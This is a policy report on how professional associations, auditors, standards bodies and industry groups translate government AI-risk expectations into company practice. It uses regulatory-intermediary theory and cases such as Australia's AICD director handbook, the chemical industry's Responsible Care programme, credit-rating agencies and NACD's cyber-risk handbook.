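# How professional associations turn AI safety expectations into company practice

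## What stands between a rule-maker and a company

Professional associations are organizations for people who do the same kind of work, such as company directors, auditors, privacy staff and engineers. They train their members, publish guidance and award certificates, and some write technical standards. They also bring public policy into companies. Governments, regulators and safety institutes now publish a good deal about how companies should control the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), but many of the people who would have to act on it learn about it second-hand, from a director institute's guide, an exam syllabus, an auditor's checklist or a clause of a standard.

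In this report, an expectation is anything a public body or rule-maker wants companies to do about AI risk, whether or not the law requires it. Translation means rewriting an expectation as questions, controls, courses or clauses that a company can use.

Australia's federal government has eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles, the last of which is accountability. In October 2025 the government's National Artificial Intelligence Centre turned such principles into six practices in its *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025). The first practice, on accountability, tells an organisation to make one senior leader the overall owner of AI governance, with enough authority and understanding to oversee all its AI use. Eight months later the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), which trains and represents board members, issued a new edition of its handbook, *A Director's Guide to AI Governance*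 (2026), with the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney. The handbook restates the six practices and lists questions for directors to put to management, including whether the organisation has identified a role with key accountability for AI governance and use. The minister for industry's foreword likens the handbook to the government's guidance. More than 2000 directors joined the launch webinar, according to Shaw's *Governing AI in the agentic era* (2026).

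The Centre's practices are voluntary, the AICD offers only general guidance, and the government confirmed in December 2025 that it would not introduce a standalone AI law. Directors are still bound by the older duty of care and diligence in the Corporations Act, which the corporate regulator reads as covering the adoption and use of AI. The AICD's question may not derive from the Centre's practice, despite their resemblance. The AICD published its first edition in 2024, before the six practices existed, and the new edition also cites the prudential regulator's call for clear ownership of AI systems from design to retirement. The safest reading is that several public bodies wanted AI systems to have a named owner, and the AICD turned that expectation into a question directors could ask in meetings.

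### Regulator, intermediary, target

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) sets out a political science model that adds a third party to the usual two-party picture of regulation. In this RIT model, the regulator (R) makes the rule, and the intermediary (I) stands between the regulator and the target (T), the company whose conduct the rule should change. An intermediary is anyone who works with a regulator, directly or indirectly, to "affect the behavior of a target", a phrase that *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* (Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019) quotes and builds on. Intermediaries need neither a contract nor a legal mandate, so the AICD qualifies, as would a certification firm or a campaign group that monitors factories.

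A body can become an intermediary in several ways. *Intermediary roles in regulatory programs* (Kourula, Paukku and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes assignment, where the regulator defines the role, from appropriation, where the intermediary takes up the role itself, and promotion, where the companies or people under the rule push the intermediary forward. The AICD looks like a mixture of the last two, since it says it wrote the new edition in response to strong demand from directors. The route affects what the intermediary does later, because a regulator usually wants a common minimum, whereas companies that promote an intermediary may want to resist the rule or use it against competitors.

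Intermediaries work at several stages in the life of a rule. They help companies implement it by explaining it, training people and supplying templates, and they monitor what companies do. They enforce it less often, generally by withholding or withdrawing something they grant themselves, such as a certificate or a membership. They also use what they learn from companies to influence the rule-maker. For example, auditors who certify fisheries for the Marine Stewardship Council, a private scheme for sustainable fishing, learn from practice where the rules fail and use that knowledge to influence the Council's revisions. Brès and colleagues take this case from a study by Auld and Renckens, and propose that such informal influence may matter more than the formal job. They do not measure this, but the possibility is a good reason to look at who advises on the next version of a rule as well as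 who applies the present one.

Intermediaries can also form chains. *Introducing regulatory intermediaries* (2017) describes one in which the US Food and Drug Administration, short of inspectors, engages private auditors to monitor food imports and empowers other private bodies to accredit those auditors. The Australian chain is similar but looser. It runs from ethics principles to the Centre, to the AICD and its university partner, to a director, and then to the manager who must answer the question, and each party along the way chooses what to keep.

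### What the middle party brings, and how it fails

A regulator accepts this loss of control because the intermediary has capacities it lacks. Abbott and his co-authors name four. Operational capacity is the staff, money and channels to reach many targets. Expertise is knowledge of the subject or of the companies. Independence is distance from both the regulator and the targets. Legitimacy means that the targets accept the intermediary as entitled to speak to them, often because it represents them. Kourula and colleagues class the first two as resources an organisation owns and the other two as features of its relationships. The distinction is useful because an association can hire or borrow expertise but cannot acquire independence in the same way.

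On these four measures, the AICD is strong in reach and in standing with directors. Much of its technical expertise comes from the university institute. Its independence is doubtful because it represents the people it advises, though directors listen to it partly because it represents them. Most membership bodies face the same trade-off.

When one party dominates another so far that the dominated party no longer does its own job, scholars speak of capture. In the two-party picture the worry is that companies capture the regulator. Abbott and colleagues argue that further varieties appear once an intermediary is involved, and with professional associations four are worth watching for:

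- Companies capture the regulator, now with an association to press their case.
- Companies capture the intermediary. An association that depends on its members' fees has a motive to write guidance they will find comfortable.
- The intermediary captures the regulator, typically after the regulator has let its own expertise lapse. Power gained this way is hard to take back, as Kruck (2017), in *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries*, shows for credit-rating agencies.
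- The regulator captures the intermediary, which then passes on official wording and loses the trust that made it useful.

Selecting intermediaries well is part of the remedy. The concluding article, *Enriching the RIT Framework* (2017), traces such failures to intermediaries' character, goals and origins, and stresses how they are chosen and by whom.

### Why AI rules need so much interpreting

Under this model, we should expect intermediaries to do most where rules are broad or ambiguous. A speed limit needs little explanation, but a request for "meaningful human oversight" of an AI system leaves open who should watch, how closely, and what that person must be able to stop. Brès and colleagues point out that no rule can be wholly explicit, because every attempt to spell one out introduces new terms that also need explaining, so some of its meaning is always left to interpretation. A company's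 own lawyers or a consultant may do the interpreting, but the advantage of an association doing it is that many companies will then read the rule in the same way.

Expectations for AI are broad for reasons that will not soon go away. The same model can draft a marketing email or screen job applicants, so the National Artificial Intelligence Centre asks organisations to decide how much oversight each system needs, based on its autonomy and the stakes. The technology also changes faster than most rules. The AICD rewrote its handbook after two years, largely because chatbots had given way to agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with some independence. Kruck argues that public regulators find it especially hard to keep up with private intermediaries in technical fields marked by uncertainty and rapid change.

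There are also few specialised regulators. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 144 bodies that help govern general-purpose AI, meaning models that can serve many uses, and only nine are dedicated AI regulators. Four in five of the 144 are older than their AI mandate, and most of the work has gone to bodies that already had other duties and rely on existing relationships. Seventeen of the jurisdictions have provisions on evaluating AI, but in eleven of these self-assessment is the majority model, so developers test what they built or deployers test what they adopted. Associations could therefore fill a gap by providing independent assurance, a checked statement by someone other than the person responsible. But broad rules are the easiest to water down, and intermediaries need latitude to be useful, which also makes their work hard to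 check.

### Directors, auditors and standard-writers

Professional associations differ greatly in what they can demand. *Mapping and understanding the AI governance ecosystem* (Casovan and Sentinella, 2025), produced for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists standard setters separately from professional associations, whose work it describes as research, conferences and certification. This report treats the two together because both turn a rule-maker's expectations into something companies can use.

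Director institutes have the best access to a company's leadership but the least authority over it. In Australia or the United Kingdom, a person can usually sit on a board without belonging to an institute. An institute can set conditions for membership and for its own qualifications, and it can expel members, but it cannot make a board put AI on the agenda. It therefore relies on courses and questions. The Institute of Directors' *AI governance in the boardroom*, the British counterpart of the Australian handbook, offers guiding questions and principles for oversight. The Institute also works with the government department responsible for technology on its AI policy, so influence runs in both directions between rule-makers and directors.

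Auditors' associations have more power over their members. In many countries an accountant needs a licence, or membership of a recognised body, to sign a company's audit report, and losing it can end a career. These associations can require members to follow professional standards, keep up their training and submit to discipline. Internal auditors, who work inside the company and report to its board, generally need no licence, and their association has less power over them. Neither kind of association can order a company to install an internal control, which is a procedure that prevents or detects a specified error or breach. Auditors test the company's controls and report on them, noting any that are missing. Pressure on the company comes from a board, lender, investor or regulator that reads the report and can act on it.

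Standards organisations decide what a company must do to claim that it follows a standard, but a company that makes no such claim has no obligation to them. The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are national standards bodies, not companies. For many of its standards, as Brès and colleagues describe, ISO also sets procedures for the auditors who certify companies, and those auditors must first be accredited. Purchasers can then demand the certificate. Legislators can also give a standard legal effect, as the European Union does for many products. In *Understanding Regulatory Intermediaries*, Medzini describes the European system as a fragmented and partly privatised network of intermediaries, and asks how legitimate and effective it is.

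Professional associations can influence companies even though they have little power to compel them. *The Iron Cage Revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 1983) argues that organisations in the same field come to resemble one another partly because people with the same training and professional networks carry the same idea of proper conduct from one employer to the next. *Theorizing Change* (Greenwood, Suddaby and Hinings, 2002) found that accounting associations in Canada helped to legitimise large firms' expansion from audit into business advice by presenting it as consistent with the profession's values. However, powerful firms already wanted that change. The case doesn't show whether associations can do as much for changes that firms would prefer to avoid, and an AI expectation that delays a product is likely to be one of those.

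### Whose expectations, and which companies

Associations get AI expectations from a few main sources. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is binding law that grades duties by risk and can apply to organisations outside the Union. Model providers may sign the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in 2025, to show that they meet the Act's duties for such models. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2023, is voluntary and divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Much of the rest is national guidance, such as Australia's. Some governments, including Britain's, publish general principles and leave existing regulators to apply them under existing law.

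These documents address two kinds of company. A deployer uses AI systems in its business, usually ones it bought from another company. A developer makes the systems or the models beneath them, and a frontier developer is one of the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Australia's National Artificial Intelligence Centre widened its 2025 guidance to cover developers as well as deployers, with the same six practices for both, although the two control different things. A bank that buys a model can decide where to use it, who reviews its output and when to switch it off, but it has no say in how the developer trained the model or what tests came before release. The Centre tells buyers to request proof that a supplier has tested its system properly, and the AICD adds that buyers stay accountable for risks that begin with their vendors. A large customer may get a useful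 answer when it requests proof of testing, but a small firm on a standard subscription has little to bargain with.

Most members of director institutes and auditors' associations work for or advise deployers, because deployers far outnumber developers. The decisions that matter most for the riskiest models are made before deployment, by a much smaller group of people. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, almost no law in the jurisdictions it covers applies to a model before its developer releases it, outside the direct effect of EU law and South Korea's 2025 Framework Act.

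## Choosing the association for the job

A rule-maker choosing an association should first identify the people whose conduct has to change. The expectation that "companies should report serious AI incidents" doesn't specify who they are. Typically, an engineer or a customer-service worker notices a problem, a manager decides whether it is serious, a lawyer approves the wording of the report, and the board influences all of them by how it treats people who bring bad news. A director institute reaches only the board. After identifying everyone involved, the rule-maker can list the bodies that already train them, license them or write the documents they work from.

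That list settles the question of reach. The other capacities that Abbott and his co-authors name (expertise, independence and legitimacy) can then serve as tests, along with who funds the body and what it can do to a member who ignores it. Funding overlaps with independence but is easier to check, because accounts show where the money comes from. It also helps to ask when the body last imposed a sanction, since the power to expel members means little if nobody expects the body to use it. Legitimacy has to be judged separately for each audience, because a body that companies trust may have no standing with the public.

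### One expectation, four bodies

Incident reporting is a good example because legislators have already written it into law. According to Langenbucher's *AI Gatekeepers* (2026), a legal working paper on the firms that check AI compliance, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will review incident reports from large frontier developers. The table below compares four bodies that might turn this expectation into company practice. Its entries are judgements about typical bodies, and a particular institute or committee may do better or worse.

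| | Director institute | Auditors' body | Standards committee | Industry association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it reaches** | Board members, mostly of deployers | External or internal auditors | Engineers and compliance staff who work from the standard | Executives and policy staff of member companies |
| **Expertise** | Oversight, with little technical depth | Testing records and controls | Definitions and procedures | First-hand knowledge of incidents |
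| **Independence from the target** | Weak, as it represents the people it advises | Moderate, as professional rules demand it | Depends on who can afford to take part | Weakest, as its members are the target |
| **Legitimacy** | High with directors | High with boards and investors | High with engineers, and with regulators if the law cites the standard | High with members, low with a sceptical public |
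| **Who pays** | Members, through fees and courses | Members, whose own clients are the companies they audit | Participants' employers and buyers of standards | The companies whose conduct is in question |
| **What it can do to someone who ignores it** | Withhold a qualification or expel the director | Discipline the auditor, but not the company | Nothing itself, though a certifier can refuse a certificate | Expel the company |
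| **Best use here** | A board question about who decides to report, and how fast | A comparison of the incident log with the reports sent | A shared definition, form and deadline | Sharing lessons between developers |

None of the four associations meets every criterion, so it makes sense to split the work among them. The definition of "serious incidents" should come first, because auditors cannot test for them if each company decides what the term means. Auditors can then find incidents that a company logged but did not report. They will miss incidents that nobody logged, which is one reason for directors to ask how staff raise problems. The industry association is the weakest on independence and, usually, on sanctions, though it is the most tempting choice for frontier developers, who already have one in the Frontier Model Forum.

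### An industry association without sanctions

The US chemical industry has tested what such an association can do. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its main trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices covering areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergencies.

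The codes told companies what to do but set no level of performance. They called for ongoing reductions in waste without saying how large, so a company could comply by using less office paper, as King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association's policy was to remove members that persistently broke the codes, but it had expelled none for this, and a member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often limits how far competitors may punish one another.

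Optimists thought informal pressure might be enough. Executives could shame laggards in private meetings, managers could absorb new norms, and companies could copy each other's best methods. DiMaggio and Powell thought much the same pressures made organisations in a field alike. Sceptics expected dirty firms to join to hide their poor records (adverse selection) and then make little effort (moral hazard), since outsiders could not tell a good member from a bad one. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding, because the damage from a failure often falls more on the whole industry than on any one firm.

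King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms, using emissions that plants reported to the federal government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each sector and year they then estimated what a facility of a given size would emit, and scored every facility on the difference:

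relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from size and sector

A positive score meant a plant was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox averaged the scores across each firm's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and measured improvement as the fall in the score from one year to the next.

Larger and better-known firms were more likely to join, as were firms that polluted more than expected for their sector. In one model, members cut their pollution more slowly than non-members. In another, which controlled for fixed differences between firms, the two groups did not differ significantly. The whole industry was getting cleaner, but Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Falling emissions at a member company were therefore poor evidence that the programme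 worked.

Slower improvement among members does not prove that membership caused it, since firms that find pollution hard to cut may have more reason to join. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger address this by predicting a plant's membership partly from the circumstances of the same firm's other plants. For example, if local pressure over a New Jersey plant makes Dow Chemical more likely to join, Dow's Louisiana plant enters the programme too, although local conditions there have not changed. Any resulting change in the Louisiana plant's emissions should therefore come from membership.

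Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found no reduction in pollution relative to comparable plants outside the programme. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9% relative to those plants. The average plant was cutting such pollution by 6% a year, so joining offset about a year of progress. The method assumes that a cleaner process at one plant does not make it much cheaper to clean up another plant of the same firm. They tested this assumption statistically, but it is a strong one for a programme meant to spread know-how. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) extended the sample to 3,278 plants and again found that members did worse.

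*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) found that members did have fewer accidents between 1988 and 2001. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) found no such advantage between 1995 and 2010, either because the early gains ran out or because the rest of the industry caught up. The paper suggests that all plants have their own reasons to prevent accidents. If so, an association without sanctions can speed up what companies already want to do. For AI, that might include protecting models from theft, but probably not reporting embarrassing failures to a regulator.

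### What outside checks changed

In 1992, campaigners telephoned 192 of the chemical association's member facilities with nine questions about policies that its programme required members to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. The association tightened its checks in stages. In 1996 it introduced reviews by industry peers, but these were not audits and did not identify breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the information.

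In 2002 the association approved certification by outsiders, and from 2005 it required every member to be certified and to renew every three years. Li and colleagues compared 1,460 member and non-member facilities before and after the change and found no significant effect on accidents. However, they cite evidence from Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) that members reduced pollution more than non-members did once certification came in. They explain the difference by arguing that certification helps where a programme has been failing and adds little where it already works. Certification may not account for all of the reduction in pollution, because the association also replaced its old codes with a new management system in the same period.

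The nuclear power industry's association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, found another source of pressure in the federal regulator. It has twice given the regulator its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the regulator ordered a shutdown. Members knew the regulator could punish them, so the association did not need to do so itself.

More such codes are likely for AI if the industry follows the usual pattern. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter published by the US National Academies, observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. A rule-maker who receives such a code should ask whether outsiders check compliance, whether it requires results as well as activities, and whether a regulator learns of serious breaches. If all three answers are no, the association may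 still be useful for sharing information, but the rule-maker needs another way to get companies to meet the expectation.

### A body the regulator cannot replace

A strong intermediary creates a different problem, as Kruck shows for credit-rating agencies, private firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. US regulators used ratings in a few rules in the 1930s and in many from the 1970s. Ratings helped determine, for example, what an institution could invest in and how much capital it had to hold. By 2004 at least eight federal statutes, some fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and regulations referred to them. Using ratings saved regulators money and effort because they did not have to judge credit risk themselves.

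But the borrowers paid for the ratings, and their fees supplied 80 to 95% of the agencies' income. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies greatly underestimated the risk of mortgage-backed securities. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave federal regulators one year to replace ratings in their rules with other criteria. By the end of 2016, the regulators had made only a minority of the required changes.

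The rating agencies had no ready replacement. The Federal Reserve said that supervisors lacked the resources to rate individual assets regularly across hundreds of institutions. Letting banks use their own internal ratings would have meant letting them judge themselves, and a public rating agency had few supporters. Removing references to ratings also changed less than legislators had hoped, since investors kept using ratings because other investors did. Kruck compares the original grant of authority to ten units of power, which an agency uses over 25 years to gain a hundred more, so that taking back the ten makes little difference.

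Kruck expects such an intermediary to be harder to remove the more power it had at the start, the more authority the regulator hands over, and the longer the arrangement lasts. The qualities that make a body worth choosing therefore also make it hard to control. Adding competitors may not help, because where the regulated companies pay the intermediaries, Kruck warns, more competition may push intermediaries to please them. A regulator that wants to cite a private AI standard or certificate in a rule would do better to keep some staff who could do the same work, and to set a date when the reference expires unless renewed.

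### Enlisting an existing body or creating a new one

A new body avoids an incumbent's habits and clients, but starts without staff, reach or reputation. The EU faced this problem with the AI Act. Lawmakers first wanted outside bodies to assess more high-risk systems, but Langenbucher writes that they retreated, partly to avoid making member states build those bodies in a rush. Where products such as medical devices already needed an outside assessment, the existing assessors also check the AI requirements. Providers of most other high-risk systems may assess their own systems. The main exception is certain biometric systems, such as facial recognition, which need an outside assessment only if harmonised standards are missing or the provider has not fully applied them.

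The EU's Digital Services Act uses intermediaries differently, and Medzini's *Two Paths to Delegation* compares the two laws. Under the Digital Services Act, users can appeal a platform's decision about their content to an independent body that a member state has certified. The first such body in Ireland was the Appeals Centre Europe, described in *Regulatory intermediaries in content moderation*. Its funding came from the trust that also supports the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions for Meta. The two bodies operate independently, but the connection drew attention at once. A new body needs money before it has any income, and the organisations most willing to provide it may have an interest in the body's decisions.

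There are options between enlisting an existing association and building a new profession. New York is placing its AI office inside an existing financial regulator, which can lend it staff and procedures. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress kept private auditors in place and created a public board to oversee them. Enlisting an association is the better default when it has access to the right people, some independence, and a sanction it uses. When no such association exists, creating a public overseer for an existing profession will usually be quicker than building a new profession, and it leaves the regulator with some expertise of its own.

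### The new market in AI checks

Many of the bodies that now offer to check AI systems are firms, not associations, and Langenbucher calls them AI gatekeepers. In the theory of financial markets, a gatekeeper is an outsider who can obstruct misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an auditor does by declining to approve accounts. Langenbucher divides AI gatekeepers into three groups. Established auditors and law firms have a reputation to lose, but may also sell consulting to the companies they check. Specialist start-ups may know more about the technology, but have little reputation at stake and may win business by being lenient. Publicly accredited bodies need a public authority's approval before they start work and remain under its supervision. This group includes the EU's "notified bodies", which assess products against EU law. They must be independent of the provider and may not sell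 consultancy that could compromise their judgement.

After the failures of the rating agencies, some legal scholars proposed strict liability for gatekeepers, which would make them pay for certain harms without proof that they had been careless. Injured outsiders could sue, and courts would not have to decide what reasonable care meant. Langenbucher thinks strict liability is unsuitable for AI gatekeepers. Terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" lack the settled meaning that "materiality" has in accounting, and the laws are new and vague. A gatekeeper usually checks one issue, such as bias, with limited access to the model and data, while the public may take its certificate as approval of the whole product. A gatekeeper liable for harms it could not have found would probably recommend too many precautions.

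Even ordinary liability for carelessness is uncertain. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company, filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German firm TÜV Rheinland was its notified body, responsible for certifying its compliance with EU rules. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections or examine devices, and left liability to national law. Germany's federal court then cleared TÜV, whereas French courts found it negligent over the same conduct. EU rules on medical devices now require notified bodies to make unannounced visits.

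Langenbucher's alternative combines disclosure with rules on how gatekeepers work. Gatekeepers would publish their general testing methods and give each client a short certificate or score without revealing the client's confidential details. They would be subject to accreditation and independence rules like those for notified bodies. At the client, something like an audit committee would help engineers, lawyers and directors understand one another and protect the gatekeeper from pressure by management. Langenbucher concedes that publishing methods could give away a gatekeeper's commercial advantage and lock in immature tests too early, but accepts these drawbacks because outsiders otherwise cannot spot a bad gatekeeper.

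The case against strict liability rests on legal reasoning, not on data about how AI gatekeepers behave. It will weaken as standards settle, or if the law gives gatekeepers access to a model's internals and training data. For now, accreditation is a better thing to look for than strict liability. New York City's law on automated hiring tools falls far short of accreditation. It requires a bias audit by someone with no financial interest in the employer or the vendor, but the auditor needs no licence.

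Medzini asked people who work in standard-setting and assessment in Europe how well the system functions. The study combined documents, expert interviews and workshops, and covered medical devices, certification under data protection law, and high-risk AI. It identified four groups of intermediaries, who saw benefits in the division of roles, flexibility for the market and accountability. Medzini argues that their familiarity with procedures can make assurance more effective. Because the system employs them, their praise is weaker evidence than a measured fall in harm would be, and their complaints deserve more weight. Medzini lists unrealistic expectations from legislators, rigid rules, and participation costs high enough to put weaker parties at a disadvantage. A rule-maker who enlists a standards committee may therefore need to pay for consumer groups and small firms to attend.

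## Reaching company boards through director institutes

Boards had to deal with cybersecurity years before AI. Both are technical, change quickly and tend to be left to specialists well below the board. Governments care about both partly because private companies run systems that many other people depend on. How director institutes handled cybersecurity is therefore a useful guide to what they can do with expectations about AI.

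### An American handbook on cyber risk

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD) is the main institute for board members in the United States, with more than 23,000 members in 2023. In 2014 it published a handbook on cyber risk with the insurer AIG and the Internet Security Alliance, a trade association that deals only with cybersecurity. New editions followed in 2017, 2020, 2023 and 2026. The fourth, NACD's *Director’s Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2023), sets out six principles, which in shortened form are:

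1. Treat cybersecurity as a strategic risk to the whole enterprise, not just an IT risk.
2. Understand the legal implications of cyber risk for the company.
3. Have adequate access to expertise, and give the subject regular time at board meetings.
4. Expect management to set up a company-wide framework with adequate staff and budget.
5. Discuss the financial exposure, and which risks to accept, reduce or transfer, for example through insurance.
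6. Encourage collaboration with industry and government.

The sixth principle was new in that edition, and NACD and the Alliance had developed it with the World Economic Forum. The principles don't define "adequate", so each board has to work out what it means. NACD kept them general to encourage discussion and let boards adapt them to their size and industry. The more concrete advice is in 14 tools on matters such as ransomware, incident response and mergers.

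Federal agencies supported the handbook from early on. According to NACD (2017), it was the first non-government resource that the Department of Homeland Security featured on the website of its voluntary cybersecurity programme. By 2023, staff of the FBI, the Secret Service and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal body for cyber defence, were contributing material. One of the handbook's tools covers reporting an incident to the FBI, and another covers talking to CISA. The agencies needed companies to call them after an attack, and the handbook let them make that request to directors through the directors' own institute.

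CISA's director, Jen Easterly, wrote the foreword to the 2023 edition. Part of it is more demanding than the principles and gives boards advice they can act on at their next meeting. Easterly wrote that boards should make sure the threshold for reporting suspicious activity to senior management is not too high, and that boards should hear about "near misses" as well as successful intrusions.

Some of the other contributors sold services related to the advice. AIG sells cyber insurance, and the fifth principle includes insurance as a way to transfer risk. Under the same principle, boards should quantify their exposure in financial terms, and one of the people credited with work on the principles came from RiskLens, whose business was putting a money value on cyber risk. The advice may still be sound, but readers should know who helped write it, and a public body that endorses the document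 endorses this advice along with the rest.

### The evidence that the handbook worked

NACD describes the handbook as one of very few sets of cybersecurity practices for boards that outsiders have assessed and found to improve results. It bases this claim on work by PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, and a research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management.

NACD gives no reference for what it calls PwC's review of the handbook, but the benefits it lists match those in PwC's *Turnaround and transformation in cybersecurity*, a report on the firm's 2015 survey with the magazines CIO and CSO. More than 10,000 executives and IT managers responded. The share who said their board took part in setting the security budget rose from 40% to 46% in a year, and board involvement in four other security matters rose by three to seven percentage points. PwC mentioned NACD's guidelines and said boards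 appeared to be listening. Security spending had risen by 24%, and PwC wrote that this "may be no coincidence" given that more boards were discussing the budget.

PwC's survey does not test the handbook's effect, because the 24% is an average for all respondents and PwC's discussion of boards does not separate companies that used the handbook from those that did not. Respondents also detected 38% more security incidents than the year before, which would have been reason enough to spend more. The survey went by email to the magazines' readers and PwC's clients, and 63% of those who answered were outside North America, where an American institute has less influence.

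The MIT evidence sounds stronger because it includes a large number. Zeijlemaker (2022), in *As cyber attacks increase, here's how CEOs can improve cyber resilience*, compared two chief executives over 60 months. The first controls costs, complies reasonably well with security standards and reacts to attacks as they come. The second has adopted the World Economic Forum's version of the principles, anticipates threats and reports regularly to the board. The second has up to 85% fewer incidents and probably lower costs.

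Both executives are profiles in a computer simulation that reuses data from one anonymous large company. Zeijlemaker assumed that an executive who adopts the principles also becomes proactive, then used the simulation to calculate how much a proactive approach helps. Because the simulation assumes this change, it cannot show whether real boards and executives become more proactive after reading the principles, which is what NACD needed to show.

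Others repeated the claim in stronger terms. The Alliance dropped the words "up to" when it announced the work in Internet Security Alliance's *MIT Research Documents Effectiveness of Consensus Cyber Risk Oversight Principles*. Easterly cited the MIT result in the foreword and told directors that the handbook "works". A flyer for the fifth edition, NACD's *Director’s Handbook on Cyber-Risk Oversight* (2026), calls the principles "independently validated" and says they have improved security outcomes and budgeting decisions. The validation was also not very independent. NACD and the Alliance co-wrote the World Economic Forum's principles, and PwC advised the project, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Principles for Board Governance of Cyber Risk* (2021).

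The handbook may still have done some good. It was NACD's most downloaded publication by 2017, so many directors at least saw it. A real test would compare incidents or losses over time at companies whose boards adopted the principles with those at similar companies whose boards did not, much as King and Lenox did with chemical plants. Until someone does that, a public official asked to write a foreword for an AI guide should ask to see the evidence first and avoid vouching for results.

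### When the regulator asked about expertise

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, took up the same subject with binding rules on cybersecurity disclosure, which it proposed in March 2022 and adopted in July 2023 by three votes to two. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Adopts New Rules on Cybersecurity Disclosure for Public Companies* sets out the main duties. A company must disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors, and may not unreasonably delay that decision. It must also describe its cyber risk management and governance in its annual report.

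The SEC's original proposal would have required companies to disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise, if any. Cooley's *SEC Adopts Comprehensive Cybersecurity Disclosure Requirements* (2023) compares the proposed and adopted rules line by line and lists this requirement as removed. The adopted rule requires companies to disclose management's expertise instead.

NACD had opposed the item. It argued in its comment letter, quoted in Governance Intelligence's *SEC adopts cyber security rules without director expertise element*, that an expert on the board cannot make up for poor oversight and does not excuse the other directors from their duties. After the vote, it told Inside Cybersecurity that a regulator affecting board composition in this area was "regulatory overreach". It also criticised the deadline for reporting incidents, saying companies might have to reveal an attack before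 fixing the weakness.

The argument about experts has some merit, because a board with one specialist may leave everything to that person. The AICD later gave similar advice about AI. But the SEC had not proposed that boards appoint an expert. A company without one could have said so and explained how its board managed. Companies might still have felt pressure to recruit one, although Erik Gerding, a senior SEC official, said the proposal was not meant to influence who sits on boards. NACD's position was also awkward because two years earlier it had put its name to the World Economic Forum's principles, one of which was that boards should incorporate cybersecurity expertise into their governance.

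Many companies made similar disclosures anyway. *What's Next for Director Cyber Expertise?* (2023) cites figures from the accounting firm EY showing that 61% of companies disclosed in 2023 that they were looking for cybersecurity expertise on the board, and reports that such disclosures had been rising. However, a company that looks for expertise may not find it, and investors cannot easily compare voluntary statements. In a statement on the SEC website, one commissioner urged the agency to keep considering the requirement.

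NACD willingly passed on the government's message about cyber risk but opposed a rule that would have exposed its members' qualifications. Anyone who enlists a director institute on AI should expect both help and opposition. The institute will probably help explain a rule to directors, but a rule-maker should not rely on its view alone when the rule concerns directors themselves.

### The British code

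In Britain, by contrast, the government wrote the text and director bodies had a smaller part. It published the *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* in April 2025 for boards of medium and large organisations. The code has 22 short actions under five headings: risk management, strategy, people, incident planning, and assurance and oversight. It comes with free training and a toolkit. In NEDonBoard's *Cyber is a boardroom issue*, the head of one director body writes that the body helped to shape the code and the training modules.

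Several of the actions are specific enough for an outsider to check. Boards should require formal reporting at least once a quarter, choose metrics, and agree a tolerance for each. They should confirm that the company rehearses its incident plan at least once a year with the people who would be involved. Directors should take training themselves and decide who is responsible for cyber risk among both the executives and the non-executive directors, who sit on the board but do not run the company.

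The tolerances are the most useful part. The government does not know how many hours of downtime a hospital or a retailer can survive, so it expects each board to set its own limit. Once a board has agreed that a critical system may be down for no more than four hours, for example, management knows when it has to report a failure, and a later reviewer can check whether it did.

Most of the other actions begin with "gain assurance", which the code defines as obtaining confidence or verification, often through audits, reviews or outside checks. Because the definition doesn't require these checks, a director could be satisfied by a reassuring presentation. The code also has no legal force of its own. The UK government says it is monitoring uptake and asking for feedback. It wants organisations that apply its separate code on the security of AI systems to follow this one too, so some British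 boards already have a model for AI oversight that includes quarterly reports and tolerances.

### The Australian guide to AI

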